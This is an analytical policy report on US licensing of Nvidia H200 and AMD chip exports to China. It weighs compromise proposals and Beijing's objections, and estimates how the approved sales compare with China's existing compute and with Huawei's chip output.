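Huang gives another reason to think the H200's age offers limited protection. He told Patel that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper chips, arguing that China's own chips, which he considers roughly as good, are therefore sufficient for advanced AI. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so by the same reasoning it is sufficient too.

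The remaining issue is quantity, and Huang says the United States should always have more compute than China. Patel replied that extra compute helps Chinese developers however much they already have, because they can train a better model or run more copies of one. His example was Anthropic's Mythos. Since an American company had the model first, other American companies had time to fix the vulnerabilities it could find. Huang answered that China already had the compute to train such a model, and that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. Such talks could reduce the danger, but Washington could hold them with or without chip sales.

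### Money for American research

Supporters also argue that legal sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports. Any profitable sale does this, but the argument matters for policy only if Nvidia would do noticeably less research without sales to China.

That seems unlikely at the scale of the licensed sales. In December 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales to China could bring in $10 billion a year, according to Commersant. Nvidia nearly reached that pace in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but H200s for China made up only about 2% of its data center revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that Huang told investors in 2025 that any Chinese sales would be "a bonus".

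He has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. That would be about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue at the October quarter's pace, enough to matter more for research. But Nvidia would have to win the entire market to earn that much, and the January rule limits which chips it can sell there and how many. When Nvidia can already sell everything its suppliers can make, chips for China bring in extra money only if they use parts or capacity that no one else wants.

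### Whether legal sales are easier to watch

A license application gives BIS information about the buyer's site and customers that it would not get from a smuggled sale. Supporters add that although smuggling shows that controls can be evaded, it does not show that tighter controls would work. A company that can legally buy the chips it wants has less reason to pay a smuggler for them.

Licensing works for companies that qualify and are satisfied with H200s. A military laboratory still cannot get a license, and an AI developer that wants Blackwell chips still has to rent them abroad or buy them illegally. Licensing could even help smugglers if a licensed buyer passes its chips on. BIS will learn more from licensing sales than from refusing them only if it checks what happens to the chips after delivery, in addition to collecting promises beforehand.

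Nvidia's assurances have lost much of their credibility. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he denied that there was evidence of smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the senators that he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, probably through its "customer's customer's customer" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He said Nvidia would deploy tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to curb the smuggling.

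## Positions between refusal and sale, and Beijing's view

The January 2026 rule is already a compromise, since it sets a fixed performance ceiling and caps exports of each chip model to China at half its US sales. BIS can check both limits against chip specifications and sales records. Most other compromises would depend on what China can make, how much compute it has or what a buyer does with the chips. These factors are closer to Washington's concerns but much harder to measure.

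### A ceiling tied to China's best chip

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in August 2025. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China makes in commercial quantities. BIS would use a yearly intelligence assessment to set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips, but they would not automatically benefit when Nvidia improved its products.

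Moolenaar put the idea into the SCALE Act in April 2026. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, the Commerce Department would publish measurements of China's AI hardware, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. Accounts differ on the bill's limit for exported chips. MeriTalk describes it as up to 110% more powerful than China's chips, while others put it at 110% of their performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so the first reading gives a limit of about 25,000, which is higher than the January ceiling. The second gives about 13,200, which would exclude the H200. The lower figure fits Moolenaar's original proposal much better.

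A licensing officer could buy a Huawei chip and test it, but finding out how many Huawei makes is harder. The Commerce Department estimated that the company could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The officer would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese chip. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in April 2026 that TSMC had made nearly three million processor parts for the Chinese firm Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei, and that China had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. A chip built from such parts is weak evidence of what China could make without them.

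Beijing could try to raise the limits by presenting a prototype as a mass-produced chip. Nvidia could design a chip that just meets the limits, as it did with the H20. This would comply with Moolenaar's proposal, which is meant to allow chips made for China, whereas the January rule was written to exclude them.

An Nvidia chip could also be more useful to the buyer than a Huawei chip with the same specifications, because Nvidia's software is better. Moolenaar cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips because of persistent technical problems. An equivalent Nvidia chip might have let DeepSeek finish training the model.

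### A cap on total compute

A per-chip ceiling does not limit how many chips China can buy, so in 2025 Moolenaar also proposed capping China's total compute, including its own production, at 10% of America's. The SCALE Act does not include this cap.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, favor combining the two limits. They put the current US advantage in compute at about ten to one and would let it shrink to eight or nine to one. They consider the January cap too generous because it could allow as many as 2 million H200s.

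BIS would have to estimate how many chips China has, how many it makes and imports, how many smugglers bring in and how long the chips last. The uncertainty in these estimates could easily exceed the number of chips at stake. The smuggling estimate that David Feith gave the Senate implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At a ratio of ten to one, the United States would have 20 million, and lowering the ratio to nine to one would allow China about 220,000 more. But the range of the smuggling estimate was about six times that number.

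Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that intelligence agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that if BIS updated the estimate only once a year, a mistake could lead it to wrongly approve or block a whole year's orders. They propose choosing the ratio according to which mistake would be worse. BIS would also need a way to divide the remaining allowance among applicants, since it could not tell from a single application how close China is to the cap.

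China could get around the cap by concealing smuggled chips or understating Huawei's output. Under Moolenaar's original combination, Beijing would benefit from exaggerating the quality of its chips and hiding their quantity. The cap works against his aim of keeping China dependent on American hardware. If American compute stayed the same, every additional Huawei chip would reduce how much Nvidia could sell to China under the cap.

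### Renting instead of selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that Chinese companies should rent American chips through cloud services. The provider keeps the hardware and can cut off a customer at any time. Each rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas sales offer that chance only when a buyer replaces its chips, every three or four years. American companies would also earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud provider and when the provider rents them out.

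In his 2025 letter, Moolenaar also accepted rentals, but only of chips below his ceiling for sales. Cloud companies would log each computing job and block military users and frontier training runs.

A licensing officer would then have to know who the customers are and what they are computing. A big training run is hard to hide from the provider because it occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks. Small experiments are easier to spread over several accounts, and a customer can hide its identity behind a shell company. A developer that has already downloaded its trained model can also keep using it elsewhere after its access is cut off.

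The legal definition of renting also matters. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that the Senate version of a bill on remote access covers customers who rent bare hardware, but not the same customers when they train on a platform the provider manages. A provider could escape the rule by changing the service it sells. The Carnegie Endowment likewise thinks that controls on cloud services will depend on their scope, their definitions and the technology used to enforce them.

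RAND's argument also depends on the provider being willing to cut off its customers. According to reports cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, ByteDance used a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The project cost more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of Aolani's earlier hardware. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer has little reason to report that customer. By April 2026, the committee wanted to ban Chinese access to cloud computing, and in November BIS began requiring licenses for large rentals abroad.

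### Chips for running models

The H20 licenses of 2025 came closest to a policy of selling chips for running models but not for training them. Such a policy would limit a chip's arithmetic speed but allow fast memory, so a licensing officer would need only the chip's specifications to apply it. The January ceilings are high enough to admit the H200, which is good at both training and running models.

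A buyer can get around this distinction by buying more chips. After reports that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) calculated that about 4,550 of them would meet the US definition of a supercomputer. Training methods that partly resemble running a model weaken the distinction further. BIS would have to monitor how buyers use the chips, which this policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

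### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act and the January rule's supply certifications are meant to stop sales to China from delaying American orders. The Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight, so the memory for four H200s would supply three B200s. By this estimate, American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. The calculation gives an upper estimate because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output.

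A licensing officer would have to judge whether an American customer would otherwise have received the chips or their parts. A seller could make this look unlikely by quoting long delivery times as normal, or by raising American prices until the waiting list disappears. An American competitor could place large orders to block a sale to China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the bill would make it harder for chipmakers to get a fair market price and would speed up China's own efforts.

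The Council on Foreign Relations has criticized the whole January rule on similar grounds, arguing that faithful enforcement would probably block most exports, while loose enforcement would address none of the security concerns. Another problem with giving American buyers priority is that it limits sales to China only while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with American demand, it would allow unlimited sales.

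### Beijing's objections and its own restrictions

The Chinese government rejects the premise of all these proposals, that Washington should decide how much compute China may have. On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS announced its controls on data centers abroad, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching national security and abusing export controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused it of "long-arm jurisdiction", since the new rule applied to trade between China and other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the controls disrupted semiconductor supply chains, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

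China's embassy in Washington had made a similar complaint in July about bills in Congress, telling the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But Beijing uses trade in the same way. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November.

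Beijing's long-term answer is self-reliance. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China fully controls, according to the House committee's 2026 report. The Congressional Research Service traces the policy to a 2014 plan for China to lead in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found no sign that H200 sales had changed China's push for its own chips, though it was written in February, before any of the chips were known to have arrived.

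This policy helps explain why Beijing restricted purchases of chips that Washington had cleared. Before the January rule took effect, Chinese officials told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). They had also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a certain proportion of Chinese chips. Such a quota would give Huawei and its Chinese competitors customers while still allowing developers to buy some Nvidia chips.

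Another reported reason is security. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says Beijing feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had publicly summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. The American laboratory tests don't look for hidden functions, so they can't settle the matter. Nvidia's promised tracking software might add to the suspicion.

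Beijing's pattern of approvals is better explained by a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers than by fear of hidden functions in the chips. It let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, although both companies hold data on hundreds of millions of people. The limit James described on their mainland deliveries left most of that market to Chinese chips. But officials may have both concerns, and may worry less about a chip that trains models than about one in a government data center.

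### Who in China wants the chips

Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, sees no conflict between imports and self-reliance. The House committee quotes him as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better" and eventually take the lead. On this view, China should buy American chips until it can do without them.

Some buyers pay several times the US price for banned Nvidia chips. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, describes traders in Shenzhen openly selling servers with eight of Nvidia's banned B300 chips for $3 million to $3.4 million, compared with an estimated $500,000 to $600,000 for a similar server in the United States. One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier and had risen as Washington tightened its controls. These prices reflect the risks of smuggling and may come from few sales,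 but buyers would not pay them if Huawei offered an equally good alternative.

Analysts disagree about how much the controls hurt. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts said the November rule would not stop China's progress in AI. One of them, Chen Hong of East China Normal University, attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks China has more to lose. She says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that it is "very important" for China to stop further controls.

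### Whether the contest is a mistake

Some critics think that Washington should not try to hold back China's AI at all. Sebastian Mallaby worries that the controls have ruined the chance to cooperate on the dangers of AI. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it weak may treat proposals for AI safety as another way to do so, and may refuse any limit on compute that would make its disadvantage permanent. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the November controls could affect the first official talks on AI safety, planned for the same week.

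The two governments kept talking nonetheless. They had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Days after the November controls, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the controls don't prevent every agreement, but a shared principle and a channel for talks commit both sides to little. An agreement to slow AI development would probably require inspections of data centers, and Mallaby's argument is strongest for agreements that need that much trust.

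Other critics argue that the controls can't last because they push China to replace American technology. Feith (2026) replies that China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, in large part because of the controls. The House committee cites the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, and China still can't make the most advanced chips in quantity.

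That example supports controls on chipmaking equipment more than controls on chips. Only ASML makes those machines, and each is about the size of a bus, while traders in Shenzhen can get banned Nvidia chips by phoning a supplier. Even if China's chips fall further behind Nvidia's, they could still become good enough, in large enough numbers, for most of what Chinese companies want to do. Supporters of denial can accept this and still want the controls if they think the next few years will decide who leads in AI.

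## How much computing power licensed sales would add

If every chip that BIS had approved by May 2026 reached its buyer and worked, Chinese companies would gain about as much raw computing power as a million Nvidia H100s provide. That is a little more than Huawei's likely output for 2026, about half of what China had within its borders at the start of the year, and about 4% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2026. Nvidia's known H200 sales to China amount to about a tenth of that computing power.

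### From approved chips to H100-equivalents

Researchers usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of an H100. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so it counts as one. AMD's MI325X counts as about 1.32.

1. Of the 879,868 approved chips, press accounts of the license records attribute 249,780 to Nvidia and 225,000 to AMD. The maker of the other 405,088 is not public.
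2. If those are all H200s, the approvals cover 654,868 H200s at a TPP of 15,800 and 225,000 MI325Xs at 20,900, or 15.0 billion TPP in total. If they are all MI325Xs, the total is 17.1 billion.
3. Dividing by the H100's 15,800 gives between 950,000 and 1.08 million H100-equivalents.
4. At rated powers of 700 watts for the H200 and 1,000 for the MI325X, the chips alone would draw 680 to 800 megawatts. Other server parts, networking and cooling roughly double that, to about 1.5 gigawatts.

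The electricity figure here, 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, is a little higher than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI probably had more Blackwell chips, which do more arithmetic per watt.

The AMD model is the least certain input. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* says the committee's document did not specify which models the approved companies had applied for. AMD also makes a weaker chip for China, the MI308X, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts as about two thirds of an H100. If all the AMD chips were MI308Xs, the total would fall to between 670,000 and 800,000. Approvals after May 11 would raise the total. If BIS had approved all 3.44 million chips that companies requested,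 and all of them had been H200s or MI325Xs, the total would have been at least 3.4 million.

### What China already has

ChinaTalk counted China's compute in the spring of 2026 by adding up four sources. The ranges are its 90% confidence intervals.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
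| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, about 1.8 million remain in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies about 2 million. It counts more smuggled compute, partly because it assumes more of the chips were Blackwells.

Other published figures differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million, but it excluded smuggled and rented chips. According to Epoch AI (2026), the tracker has included smuggled chips since April 30, so its total for China depends on the access date. Tao (2025), in *China's AI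 compute centers*, cites a share of roughly 15% from the same research group.

Tao also reports the official Chinese figure for June 2025, 788 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, which converts to about 800,000 H100s. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave about twice as much for the end of the year. It isn't clear which chips either number includes.

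CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The American lead in computing power was much larger than this three-to-one ratio, as CSIS acknowledges, because America's chips are faster. By ChinaTalk's figures, China's 1.5 million H20s can do only as much arithmetic as 224,000 H100s. Huawei's Chinese rivals, led by Alibaba's chip unit, had sold about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to another 204,000 H100s.

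Rented compute is the least certain part of any total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk tried to check its own count by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for their work, and again got about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, which makes their agreement somewhat more credible, but the second admits to a good deal of guessing, and both could be wrong by similar amounts.

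### What Chinese companies make in a year

Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 more than doubled during the year:

| Forecast | H100-equivalents in 2026 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 390,000 | average of two outside forecasts |
| McGuire, December 2025 | about 630,000 | one million Huawei chips, half of them the older Ascend 910C |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 880,000 | 1.5 million Huawei chips, whatever the source of their memory |
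| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | about 120,000 | 240,000 Huawei chips |

The totals for McGuire and for Chinese-made HBM come from converting chip counts with Huawei's published specifications.

Much of the disagreement is about memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Each 910C needs two dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is scarce, so one of the forecasts that CNAS averaged allowed for only 300,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 750,000 chips that use slower memory, and others that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Its total is close to the 1.5 million chips that Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

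Estimates of past output differ for a similar reason. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the dies TSMC had made for Huawei through an intermediary could yield about a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted finished chips instead, and put all the Ascend chips made since early 2024 at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Either way, the output described as "domestic" includes a lot of foreign-made dies.

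### Would permitted sales be twice China's output?

In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published three days after BIS announced the January rule, Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated the maximum sales to China that the rule's cap would allow. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, and they assumed that 85% had gone to American customers. The cap would allow half that number, or 850,000 chips. Including AMD's chips brought the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

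To estimate Chinese output, they averaged a SemiAnalysis forecast equivalent to about 230,000 H200s and a Bloomberg forecast equivalent to about 560,000. The average, 390,000, makes permitted sales 2.3 times domestic output. The ratio would be 3.9 with the lower forecast alone and 1.6 with the higher one. Using Epoch AI's later figure of 880,000 for Huawei's output, permitted sales would be about equal to it. If only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory are counted, permitted sales are more than seven times domestic output.

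The comparison also sets a cumulative cap against one year's production, so it holds for a single year only if all the permitted chips arrive in that year. CNAS's estimate of the legal maximum, 890,000 chips, is easily mistaken for a count of licensed chips because it happens to be very close to the 879,868 that BIS later approved.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire calculated that a million H200s would increase the compute installed in China in 2026 by 250%, which implies domestic output equivalent to about 400,000 H200s. If Huawei made the million chips he forecast in December, the increase would be about 160%. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports at the 890,000-chip cap would raise China's "total processing power" by more than 250%. That can only be true relative to one year's new chips, because the increase over everything China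 already had would be about 50%.

BIS approved at least 225,000 AMD chips, far more than the cap would allow under CNAS's estimate of MI325X sales. CNAS put AMD's worldwide sales of that chip at the equivalent of 97,000 H200s, or about 73,000 chips. If 85% went to American customers, the cap would let about 31,000 go to China. The sales estimate may be far too low, some of the licenses may cover another model, or BIS may have approved more chips than the cap will let AMD ship. If the cap held AMD to 31,000 MI325Xs, the million H100-equivalents would fall to 700,000 at most.

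### Next to what American companies install

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it ended the year at about 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of those were new. The five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the stock, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If they also bought 71% of the new chips, they added about 9.5 million. At that pace, they would add the equivalent of all the approved chips in five or six weeks.

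The table compares full use of the approvals with the 90,000 to 130,000 H200s that Nvidia's revenue suggests it had sold to China by late October 2026. It leaves out any AMD sales.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | All approved chips (1 million) | Nvidia's estimated sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in China, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 55% | 5% to 7% |
| The same plus rented chips | 2.8 million | 35% | 3% to 5% |
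| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 115% | 10% to 15% |
| Five US companies' additions in 2025 | 9.5 million | 10% | about 1% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 4% | about 0.5% |

The ratio of US to Chinese compute is even more sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production, because that is the smaller number. The Institute for Progress first calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling. Its later paper on Hopper chips put the same ratio at 21 or more.

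### The H200 and Huawei's chips

Huawei's top chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a higher TPP than the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI nevertheless calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, about half as powerful as an H100. One advantage of the 950 is that, unlike the 910C, it can calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which many developers now use for training. The 950DT, the version with fast memory, is due in late 2026.

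| | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP | 15,800 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 141 | 128 | 144 or 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Link to other chips, each way (terabytes per second) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 8 | 384 | up to 8,192 |

The 910C's speed and bandwidth come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and most of the other Huawei figures come from Epoch AI. Based on their specifications, it takes about 132,000 910Cs or nearly 200,000 950DTs to match the arithmetic performance of 100,000 H200s, though it probably takes more in practice. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% implied by TPP. At 60%, it would take about 167,000 910Cs to match 100,000 H200s.

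Huawei does best at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and delivers about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*. That is about as much as 300 H200s. All the chips in the CloudMatrix can exchange data at full speed at the same time, which the planned system of 8,192 chips can't do. Each chip in the planned system can send a terabyte per second into the shared network, but data for a distant chip may have to queue along the way.

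### Why adding up TPP can mislead

Full use of the approvals would add arithmetic capacity equal to about a million H100s, more than four times what China's old H20s provide. It would also add memory bandwidth, the usual limit on running a model, equal to between 1.3 and 1.5 million H100s, but the H20s already provide the equivalent of about 1.8 million. Licensed H200s would therefore increase China's capacity for training models much more than its capacity for running them.

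TPP leaves out networking too. Even in Nvidia's current Blackwell systems, each chip can exchange data only one-ninth as fast outside its rack as within it, according to Epoch AI. Two clusters with the same total TPP can take quite different amounts of time to finish the same training run, depending on how well the engineers keep the heaviest traffic within racks.

Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the program that served the model made the same Nvidia hardware produce almost five times as much text per chip. Because Huawei's software is weaker than Nvidia's, counting its chips by TPP probably overstates their useful output and understates how much H200s would add by comparison. Huawei's software could improve as Chinese developers work more on Ascend chips and report the problems they find.

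Making up for slower chips by using more of them also means more repairs and lost work, which TPP doesn't measure. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips is interrupted five or six times a day, and a run on 20,000 weaker chips eleven times. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk's total still counts chips that have burned out.

A national total also combines compute that is split among buyers and chipmakers. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips have about the computing power of 174,000 H100s, a tenth of what OpenAI had in 2025, and half of the chips come from AMD. Running one training job across both brands would be awkward because they use different software and interconnects. CSIS argues that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough compute. BIS spread its approvals over many buyers, which makes compute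 harder to concentrate unless they rent their chips to one another.

ChinaTalk gives another reason for discounting rented chips. It says data takes too long to travel between China and foreign data centers for large-scale training. A reader objected that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. That seems right, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building.

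### If the approvals are used, partly used or blocked

CNAS estimates that the cap on H200 sales to China stands at 850,000 chips, and BIS may already have approved as many as 655,000. Selling the full amount would give China the equivalent of one extra year of Huawei's chip production. H200 sales could not add much more than that under the current rule, because the cap rises with sales to American customers, who have mostly moved on to newer chips, and so it has almost stopped rising. Licensing H100s, which also fall below the rule's performance ceilings, could add up to another million chips by McGuire's count.

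Licensing the next generation of chips would add far more computing power. McGuire calculates that applying the same 50% formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, could allow 2.5 million GB300s to go to China. Even if each is counted at the B200's lower TPP, they would equal 5.7 million H100s, several times everything BIS approved by May. A decision to raise the ceilings would therefore deserve much closer scrutiny than another application for H200s.

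BIS learns little from the number of chips it has licensed if companies use only part of their approvals, as they had by November 2026. It needs to know how many chips each buyer has received from both AMD and Nvidia. Unused licenses still matter because shipments could resume, but a chip adds less to China's relative position if it arrives late. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year and an H200 arrives two years late, its share of world compute will be a ninth of what it would have been on time. Expiry dates would let BIS reassess old approvals using newer estimates, such as those of Huawei's output, which have changed considerably in nine months.

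If Beijing keeps the chips out entirely, neither granting nor revoking licenses changes how much computing power China has. Washington could then affect it only through its other rules, on memory, chipmaking equipment, smuggling and foreign data centers. Chips installed in Hong Kong would still add computing power, because mainland companies can use them over a network. As long as the licenses stay valid, Beijing can admit the chips whenever its developers run short, so China largely controls the timing of the American sales.

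## Whether sales slow China's own chip industry

Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. He repeated this to House investigators in December 2026, and The Business Times considered it the strongest argument that supporters of tighter controls still had to answer. Those supporters usually reply that Beijing would build its own chip industry whatever Washington did.

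Both claims could be right, since a government committed to self-reliance may still achieve it sooner if its chipmakers have more customers. But the evidence for each would differ. If Nvidia's absence is what helps Huawei, Huawei should lack customers while Nvidia can sell in China and gain them when Nvidia can't. If Beijing's policy matters more, China's plans for self-reliance should predate the controls, and Chinese officials should restrict purchases of American chips even when Washington allows the sales. And if Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make, their output should rise and fall with the supply of machines and parts, whether or not Nvidia can sell in China.

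### What limits Chinese output

Huawei designs its Ascend chips and now relies mainly on the foundry SMIC to make the dies. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to expose a layer several times to print fine details, which takes longer and costs more. Epoch AI expects the lack of these machines to limit SMIC to 5-to-7-nanometer-class processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

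Selling H200s doesn't change which chipmaking machines SMIC can buy. It could slow the development of replacements for the machines SMIC can't buy if it left Huawei with less money for SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei launched, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Members of Congress have proposed tightening the limits on chipmaking tools through the MATCH Act.

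Older machines also make it harder to get a high yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random with density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−DA), so larger dies are more likely to have defects. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of the Ascend 910C's roughly 665-square-millimeter dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of the newer Ascend 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason.

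Chip sales to China could slow SMIC's progress if they left it with fewer wafers to process, because yield improves with practice. But SMIC doesn't seem to lack work. In the third quarter of 2026, it used 97.3% of its capacity, and its revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, 91% of it from China, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

Those figures cover all of SMIC's factories, and most of them make less advanced chips. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives its total capacity as the equivalent of 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, about 12% of the total if these are the larger 12-inch wafers. Competition for the advanced lines is a better sign. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that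 Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, competes for them with Huawei and makers of smartphone processors. If Huawei ordered fewer wafers, SMIC could probably find other customers and keep learning.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be a tighter limit than die production. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies a month with at most 20,000 of those wafers. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stock in 2026. After that, they will depend on smugglers and Chinese memory makers, especially CXMT.

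In late October 2026, the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the kind of memory in the H200, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at the South Korean company SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarized in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with its own HBM but had not said who manufactured the memory.

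More money would not quickly fix this, because CXMT already has plenty. It made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in July, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT sells hardly any HBM yet, so its profit must come from ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide. That profit doesn't depend on whether Nvidia can sell in China.

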